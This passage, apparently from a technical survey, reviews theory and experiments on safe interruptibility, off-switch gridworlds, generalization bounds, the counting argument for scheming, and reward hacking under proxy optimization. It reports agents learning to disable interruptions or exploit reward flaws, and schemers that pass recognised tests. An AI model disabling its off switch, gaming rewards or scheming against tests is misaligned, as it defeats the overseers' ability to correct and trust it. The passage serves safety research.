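The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no rate of convergence. No physical robot can try everything infinitely often, and one that drives off a cliff may be unable to try again. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) also question the assumptions that the agent perceives its state correctly and that operators can interrupt it anywhere. They acknowledge that designers use neural networks because the number of states is practically infinite, but their theory assumes a finite number.

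Guarantees can also be proved without a table. Orseau and Armstrong modify an ideal agent that learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment, and prove that the modified agent satisfies a weaker form of safe interruptibility, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time. However, no computer can run this agent.

### Several learners at once

The guarantee can fail even with lookup tables if several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often brakes by hand, but is afraid to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking.

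The proof uses a simpler game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Interruptions push A towards 0 and B towards 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and explores by choosing at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, B plays 0 with probability 0.1, so A earns 0.1 on average from playing 0. If interruptions override B 90% of the time, that average falls to 0.01. A's Q-learning rule doesn't include interruptions, but B is part of A's environment, so interrupting B changes the rewards A learns from.

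One remedy is for every agent to learn the value of joint actions. With ten agents and four actions each, a lookup table of these values needs more than a million entries per state. The other remedy is to signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and discard that experience. Discarding works here because an interruption depends on the state and not on what happens next. If operators marked only the steps that ended in one particular place as interrupted, discarding those steps would make that place look unreachable.

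El Mhamdi and colleagues replace optimality with a condition on single updates. Given the current state, actions and estimates, interruptions must not change the probability of any possible next update. This condition doesn't cover how often each state occurs, which matters a great deal once states share parameters.

### Two states with one estimate

Suppose a network gives two states the same estimate, although their true values are 0 and 10. Fitting by least squares sets the estimate to the average of the true values, weighted by visits. If the agent visits each state half the time, the estimate is 5. If interruptions reduce the second state's share of visits to 10%, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

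If the agent also has an alternative worth 3, it chooses the pair before the interruptions and avoids it afterwards. Q-learning does not prevent this, because the interruptions have changed which states supply the data. If the interruptions had reduced visits to the first state instead, the shared estimate would have risen to 9 and the agent would still choose the pair. With a lookup table, rare visits to the second state would slow learning about it, but its entry would still approach 10.

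Given enough training, a network that can tell the states apart could also fit both values, so the size of the effect depends on the network. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions lead agents to, and suggest training more often on experience from long uninterrupted stretches. In the example, counting each visit to the second state 5 times and each visit to the first 5/9 times restores the estimate of 5. To choose these weights, the designers would have to know how much the interruptions had changed the visit rates, and no weighting can correct the estimate for a state that the agent never reaches.

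### Estimates that never settle

Estimates can also grow without limit when a method combines three features:

- function approximation;
- bootstrapping, which Hanna, in *Off-Policy Function Approximation II*, describes as using existing estimates in the learning target;
- off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one whose values the agent is learning.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy training and function approximation the deadly triad. Q-learning under interruptions already bootstraps from off-policy data, so replacing its lookup table with a neural network adds function approximation, the third element.

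A teaching example from Hanna shows how value estimates can diverge when two states share a single weight w. The first state has estimated value w and leads, without reward, to a second state with estimated value 2w. All true values are 0. With w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The error is 9.8, so the update raises w to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate, which raises the next target. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates w is about 115,000.

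Removing any one of the three features stops the growth. If each state had its own table entry, raising the first value would leave the second unchanged. If the target were the reward actually collected, which is 0, w would shrink by 10% per update. If the data included the step out of the second state, which ends the task with no reward, the update for that step would cut w by 40%, more than undoing the increase from the first step.

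Baird's counterexample, which Leemon Baird published in 1995, shows the same failure in a complete MDP. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. States 1 to 6 each have the estimate 2wᵢ + w₈, and state 7 has w₇ + 2w₈. The policy under evaluation always moves to state 7, but the data come from a policy that visits all seven states equally often. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. The updates for the first six states raise the shared weight w₈, with errors of 8.88, and only the update for state 7 lowers it, with an error of −0.12. The estimate for state 7 rises with w₈, and the weights diverge. The problem is realizable, since setting every weight to 0 gives exactly the right values.

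The tabular proof relies on a contraction. The expected target of each update differs from the true value by at most γ times the largest current error, and changing one table entry leaves the others unchanged. When a neural network shares weights across states, correcting the value in one state can increase the error in another. Hanna notes that the simplest and most practical off-policy methods, including Q-learning, generally lack convergence results in this setting, and suggests that they may be fine if the policy generating the data is close to the policy being learned. Frequent interruptions increase the difference between these two policies.

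### Off-switch tests

A neural network may still learn well without a convergence proof. Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this on a small grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its route crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button.

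"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms with small neural networks, training each for a million steps on 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button that disables interruptions, for a gain of only about 4 points. Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning, did not learn to press it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but its code first had to be changed so that it learned from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed. This is weak evidence about function approximation in general, because the environment has so few states that the network could act almost like a table.

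*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) returns to lookup tables and compares four algorithms on three tasks. One task is a version of the off-switch grid. In another, also from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions then become random, which makes the main reward hard to reach.

In the third task, the agent chooses between a simulation and reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the job gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When an agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs it in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The last column gives the learned policies' average reward, calculated from these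 rules.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Average reward under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa (a′ drawn from π) | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa (a′ as carried out) | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | 2.7 |

Leike and colleagues linked interruptibility to off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt classify Virtual Sarsa, which matches Safe Sarsa, as on-policy, but it behaves like Q-learning. They conclude that behaviour depends on the objective the algorithm satisfies in the limit, including which action its target uses. An agent that ignores overrides when learning does not learn to disable the off switch, but it does learn to drink the whisky because it doesn't account for its later loss of control.

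The evolution strategy, which evaluates policies only by total reward, behaves well in simulation but in reality exploits the flaw in the reward function. Q-learning exploits it in both settings and keeps getting caught. Langlois and Everitt say this arguably makes Q-learning preferable despite its lower reward, since it exposes the flaw.

The off-switch runs also broke the proof's condition that learning rates shrink. Langlois and Everitt fixed the rate at 0.1 because shrinking rates made training extremely slow. Individual Virtual Sarsa runs then fluctuated between strategies, which they think was probably due to the fixed rate. Their main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and their appendix reports 10, but the appendix records the same final behaviour in every run of a given algorithm.

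### Policy-gradient methods

Since 2025, tests have found that some language-model agents interfere with attempts to shut them down and others do not. The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa predict neither outcome, because developers usually train these agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, on a one-step task with three actions. In this task, the override favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning always chose the action with the highest nominal reward, and the evolution strategy exploited the override to get more reward. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two actions with the highest rewards and got slightly less reward than Q-learning. Langlois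 and Everitt left describing its behaviour precisely to future work.

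## Infinitely wide networks and generalization bounds

Convergence proofs for lookup tables don't hold for networks, which share weights across inputs. In an infinitely wide network, the effects of this sharing are regular enough to calculate exactly, so researchers can prove what training will produce.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(x) be a network's output for input x. If a small training step raises the output on another input x′, the output on x moves too, in proportion to

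K(x, x′) = the sum over all weights θ of (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ).

In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler gave K that name, usually shortened to NTK. In an ordinary network, K depends on the weights, so it changes during training. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K at random initialization approaches a fixed function and then stays constant throughout training. That function depends only on the network's depth, the nonlinear function its units apply, and the spread of the initial weights.

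With K fixed, training on squared error follows a linear equation. The error splits into components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and K determines the value of λ for each component. A component with λ = 1 falls to 1% of its initial size by t = 4.6, while one with λ = 0.01 takes until t = 460. The proof assumes continuous training for a fixed time, a smooth nonlinearity and a total training signal that stays bounded as width grows.

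A toy network shows why K barely changes during training in wide networks. It has a constant input of 1 and n hidden units with incoming weights uᵢ, outgoing weights vᵢ and no nonlinearity. Its output is f = (1/√n)Σuᵢvᵢ, and its kernel K is the single number S = (1/n)Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²). Training in very small steps leaves S² − 4f²/n unchanged. If S starts at 2, its average value for standard normal weights, and training moves f from 0 to 1, then S ends at √(4 + 4/n). This is an increase of 41% for n = 1, 0.5% for n = 100 and 0.005% for n = 10,000.

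In a network with n hidden units, training moves each weight by only about 1/√n, but together these changes shift the output by a full point. As n goes to infinity, training leaves the network's features (the values its hidden units compute) as they were at random initialization.

### Scalings under which features change

The factor 1/√n, not width alone, causes this result. If the factor is 1/n instead and the learning rate grows in proportion to n, training leaves S² − 4f² unchanged, and S rises by 41% at every width.

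In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified a large family of rules for scaling a network's initialization and learning rate with its width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the network's function, the infinite-width limit either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but not both. Under PyTorch's default scaling, the learning rate must shrink as 1/width to keep training stable, and the limit has a fixed kernel. They proposed an alternative, µP, under which every layer's weights change as much as stability allows. Their results cover training times that do not grow with width.

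The difference matters most for pretraining, in which a network learns features from one large dataset that later tasks reuse. Yang and Hu computed both limits for Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the fixed-kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states separated, and the infinitely wide network beat both the fixed-kernel limit and finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, and finds that pretraining remains futile in the regime that corresponds to the fixed kernel.

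Finite networks match the infinite-width theory only in some cases. Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks trained on points on a circle and on handwritten digits behaved much like the infinite-width limit. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) measured how much weights changed during training. The average change shrank with width in simple architectures, as the theory predicts, but stayed nearly constant in WideResNet, an image-recognition network. A fixed kernel is therefore a reasonable approximation for some wide, simple networks, but a poor one for a pretrained language model, because it removes the feature learning that makes pretraining useful.

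### Unlimited data and the Bayesian posterior

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, keeps the network at a fixed size and lets the number of examples N grow without limit. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. The resulting distribution, the posterior, favours regions of weight space with a low value of

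N × (average loss) + λ ln N.

Here λ is the learning coefficient, not the decay rate above. In classical statistics, where different parameters always give different predictions, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, and λ can be much smaller.

Suppose a model has two parameters a and b, each between 0 and 1, and predicts their product when the right answer is 0. Its squared error is a²b², and 5.6% of the possible settings have an error below 0.0001. If the model instead output a and b separately, with error a² + b², only 0.008% of settings would. The product model has λ = 1/2 and the other has λ = 1.

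The formula also implies a tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. If one solution's loss is 0.001 higher than another's but its learning coefficient is 10 lower, the posterior favours the simpler solution until N reaches about 117,000, and the more accurate one after that.

The theorems assume i.i.d. data, a loss that is analytic in the weights (a strict form of smoothness), weights in a bounded region, and either realizability or a weaker condition. They concern the posterior, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. The posterior includes every region of weight space, however hard it is to reach, while SGD follows one path from one starting point and stops after a finite time. If the right answer for the product model were 1 and training started at a = b = 0, SGD would never move, because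 the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other, but the posterior would concentrate near a = b = 1. Some evidence suggests that the share of weight space a function occupies is a fair guide to whether SGD finds it, but no theorem equates the two for large language models.

### A bound of 620 percentage points

Neither limit states how well a particular finite network will do on new data. Generalization bounds do, and they can be vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to |H| possible models as in the parcel-sorting example, implies that a model's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most √(ln|H|/2N), apart from a small term for the confidence level. A model stored in B bits is one of 2^B possibilities, so the bound is

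√(B ln 2 / 2N).

Seven billion 16-bit parameters take 112 billion bits. With a billion training documents as the independent samples, the bound on how far the model's error can exceed its training error is about 6.2, or 620 percentage points. The gap can never be more than 100 points, so this bound is uninformative. If the documents contained a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and these were independent, the bound would be about 0.2, or 20 points. But tokens in one document depend on each other, so the formula does not directly apply to them.

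One remedy is to reduce B by compressing the trained model into a much shorter description. The bound for the compressed model then uses the shorter length. For the bound to reach 0.2 with a billion documents, the description would have to be about a thousandth of the original size. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, achieved such compression with SubLoRA, which describes the trained model with a small number of adjustable values. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. However, the compressed models generated poor text, and the method gave vacuous bounds for still larger models.

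*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives a valid way to count tokens as data points. At each position, the method takes the loss on the actual next token and subtracts the average loss over the possible next tokens, given the text so far. This difference averages zero whatever came before. These differences therefore behave like the steps of a martingale, a process with no predictable drift, and Azuma's inequality gives them the same bound that Hoeffding's gives for independent data.

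With many more samples, much milder compression is enough. For example, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 halves the bound. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B. These were the first such bounds for models that people use in practice and that write good text.

A martingale bound of this kind limits the expected loss on newly sampled next tokens after passages in the training set, but not on new documents. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. It has no upper limit, so researchers mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions to cap it. With 32,000 possible tokens and 1% guessing, the loss cannot exceed about 15. The 0.2 in the example then becomes about 3, which is still informative because uniform guessing would have a loss of 10.4.

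Generalization bounds limit a model's average error on text like the training data. Inserting a security flaw in one context in ten thousand raises that average by at most 0.0001, far too little to detect at a tolerance of 0.2.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls a schemer. He puts the probability at about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce one, given a somewhat better than human model that pursues goals and understands its training. Much of the case rests on a counting argument, which Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote and attack. It runs as follows:

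1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have a very wide range of long-term goals and still earn high reward.
3. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, SGD should therefore be expected to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

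The claim that schemers can have so many goals holds only if scheming is a good strategy for most of those goals. Carlsmith himself doubts this. Training may keep changing a model's goals while it schemes, and the power it later gains for its goals may be too little to make scheming worthwhile.

Counting goals also assumes that a model has goals distinct from the rest of its machinery. Belrose and Pope deny this and treat a goal as a convenient description of behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating, but it would not plot to disable the classifier. The example shows that a system can select plans by an internal score without making that score a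 goal to pursue in the world. However, people do act on explicit goals, and an agent that writes plans and follows them could do the same. The fixed-kernel limit cannot settle whether trained networks have distinct goals, because a network that learns no features cannot learn an internal representation of a goal.

Saying that there are more goals of one kind than another requires a way of measuring sets of goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. Weighting permuted rewards equally, as the power-seeking theorems do, is a similar choice. One commenter replied that friendly goals would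 be rare under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author answered that most DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

Belrose and Pope use a parody to challenge the step from counting functions to predicting what SGD will find. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is right on only about 0.005% of the others, so a counting argument implies that the network will fail to generalize. In fact, networks do generalize, even though they can represent the bad functions. In an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, networks deliberately made to generalize badly fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%, while networks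 trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. Under µP, the scaling that Yang and Hu proposed, wider networks generalize at least as well as narrow ones, although they can represent more bad functions.

Replying to the post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that the count should run over programs or weight settings. Suppose programs are 100 bits long, the correct rule for addition takes 20 bits, and there are 2^50 memorizing functions that take 90 bits each. The rule leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs implement it. Each memorizing function leaves 10 bits free, so 2^10 programs implement each one, or 2^60 in total. Programs that implement the rule therefore outnumber programs that memorize by about a million to one, even though there are 2^50 memorizing functions and only one rule. This repairs the argument in principle, and it resembles the weighting by volume in singular learning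 theory. But applying it to scheming requires knowing how much of weight space schemers occupy, and Hubinger agreed that nobody understands that space well enough to say.

Scheming is also harder to detect than the memorization in the parody. New addition problems expose a network that has memorized, but a schemer gives the right answers on any test it recognizes as a test. Another commenter raised a case like Krakovna and Kramar's coin example, in which a video-game agent learned to go right, where the coin always lay, instead of learning to collect it. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the levels corrected this unintended goal, but only because going right and collecting the coin led to different rewards on those levels. Good generalization in ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence against scheming.

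Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of schemers emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, as well as a rebuttal of one argument for scheming. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, such as the claim that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones and so struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. This is less persuasive for models that reason in writing, because each step can build on text the model has already produced. Carlsmith also argues that scheming takes extra reasoning, which may reduce a model's reward. He thinks this loss probably outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, and suggests that developers could increase it by putting models under more time pressure.

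## Known and correct reward functions

Generalization bounds limit a model's error under the loss its developers chose, and the convergence proof for Q-learning assumes the reward function is correct. Calling a reward function correct assumes that some reward function captures what people want, that the designers know it, and that the proxy they use is close to it.

The assumptions that the reward function is known and that it is correct can fail separately. A warehouse owner who wants fast deliveries and unbroken parcels may have a definite trade-off between the two without being able to write it down. A reward that counts deliveries may be a close proxy for what the owner wants when every parcel is a book, but a poor one when the parcels are glassware. Most theorems about imperfect rewards assume that a true reward function exists but is unknown, and concern how close the proxy has to be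 to it. They describe how policies score, whether or not those policies pursue reward.

### Unhackable pairs

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

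In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Raising the proxy score means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the owner can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, so the owner is never worse off. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

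The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomize, an unhackable pair of reward functions is either equivalent, meaning that both rank every policy the same way, or trivial, meaning that one of them gives every policy the same total reward. The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If the pair is unhackable and not trivial, one policy is best on both functions and another is worst on both, and a weighted coin can mix the two in any proportion. Suppose some other policy matched the 40% mix, which picks the best policy 40% of the time, on the true reward but matched the 60% mix on the proxy.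 The 50% mix would then beat it on the true reward and lose to it on the proxy, making the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mix on both functions, which makes them equivalent. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because it covers any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction.

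If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the reward function until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. This guarantee can be very narrow because it covers only the policies in the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability relative to a set of two policies, the optimal one for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. The result does not cover the policies that training passes through on the way to the optimal one.

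The impossibility result depends on the set of policies and on counting every reversal, however small. If the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1 and 1 and the proxy's are 1, 1 and 1.001, the pair is hackable, but trusting the proxy loses at most about a thousandth of one room's reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition also counts behaviour that training would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

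### Selecting on a noisy score

Estimating the damage requires a model of the proxy's error. Suppose each response has a true utility V and an independent error X, and the proxy score is U = V + X. If V and X are both normal with mean 0 and equal variance, responses with a score of t have an average utility of t/2. With standard deviations of 1, getting a total of 10 from utility alone is about 70 billion times less likely than getting 5 from each, so high scores usually come from both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula, in which average utility is the score multiplied by utility's share of the variance. If the error has four times the variance of utility, the average is t/5. In this case, called regressional Goodhart, more selection always brings more utility, although less than the score suggests.

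The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the probability that X exceeds x falls as 1/x³, X exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws, while a standard normal V does so about once in 10²³. A very high score therefore almost always comes from a huge error and an ordinary utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average utility of responses scoring above t falls back to the overall average as t grows, so this selection eventually does no better or worse than none.

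### Penalties for leaving the base model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the base model. They hope that a model that stays close to the base model cannot exploit the reward model's errors.

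Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails for heavy-tailed rewards. For any target average score and any divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while diverging less than that from the base model. With the 1/x³ tail, scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the base model. A policy that raises this to 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, increases the average score by 15 at a divergence of only 0.0003. For a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024. If utility is light-tailed, its average under such a policy stays close to the base model's. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds such a policy depends on the training dynamics.

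If the error X in the reward has light tails and is independent of true utility V, optimizing the reward U = V + X under a penalty still raises utility. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. This factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and because V and X are independent, utility rises as much as it would without the error. As β approaches 0, average utility grows without limit, provided utility itself has no upper limit. The theorem as stated allows exponential tails, but the tails have to fall faster than that, because with exponential tails a weak enough penalty leaves the objective without a maximum.

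Whether average utility grows without limit also depends on the error being independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal utility with an error that has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But only responses with utility between −1 and 1 have errors, so the highest scores come from them, and the average utility of the selected responses tends to 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but the selected responses cluster near the top of the range.

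They measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal on the smaller model and were ambiguous on Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model again looked normal. A search for high-scoring text found a string that scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results describe the score, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence that the error is light-tailed. Other sources of reward may differ. Financial returns, for example, are known to be heavy-tailed.

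### What the proxy leaves out

Errors in a reward function can be systematic rather than random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case in which people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. One example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two.

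Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, for a utility of 16. Optimizing the proxy initially raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. Further optimization pushes revenue and engagement to 7.07 and the other two to 0, and utility falls to 14.1, below its starting value.

In the example the loss ends there, since pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources again. The theorem covers constraints under which cutting a neglected attribute always frees resources. Under such constraints, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy makes people worse off without limit if some neglected attribute can fall far enough. The key assumption is that changing the world indefinitely in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable, for instance because each attribute has diminishing value. Without it, the conclusion can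 be false. For example, if utility is a + b and the only limit is that a + b is at most 10, a robot that keeps trading b for a does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that updating the proxy avoids the loss. At each step the human includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and stops when all attributes add the same amount, which in the example happens at 20. The result requires a robot that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. For a robot that may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

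### Proxies that correlate under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, autonomous cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

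Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, in standard deviations:

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.375, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The most important assumption is therefore that the base policy already does, at least occasionally, everything the new one does. Unlike KL divergence, χ² grows very quickly when rare events become common. For the heavy-tailed policy above, which had a KL divergence of 0.0003, χ² is about 100 million.

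Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
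| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

For a chatbot that gives one response, visits and actions coincide, and the two penalties perform about equally. The penalties differ most in the insulin task, where small changes in each dose add up to dangerous glucose levels. The results probably overstate how well every penalty works, because each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward could not identify that strength.

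### Measured over-optimization

To measure over-optimization without paying for human labels, Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The "gold" reward from the large model rose and then fell. With d the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted

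- best of n: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the formula for best-of-n sampling was chosen using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The score from the gold reward model, which stood in for the true reward, peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

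Regressional Goodhart with normal error cannot produce the fall in true reward, because the true reward then always rises with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in open reward models, which should also prevent a fall if the errors are independent of the true reward. They therefore suspect that the errors are not independent, and that responses exploiting them tend to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

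*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the analysis. It assumes that true rewards are independent and normal, and finds that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. The data limits the gain because a policy has no information about responses outside the comparisons, so it can do no better than pick the best response among those compared. Increasing M from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only about 41%.

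Tests of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. It fitted clearly better than √M or M, but log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy.

The theorem limits how much optimizing the proxy can raise the true reward, but it doesn't predict that the true reward will fall. In its construction, the proxy equals the average true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from differences between trained reward models and this ideal. All of these experiments used a model's judgements, not people's, as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues optimized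 language models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Whether preferences form a reward function

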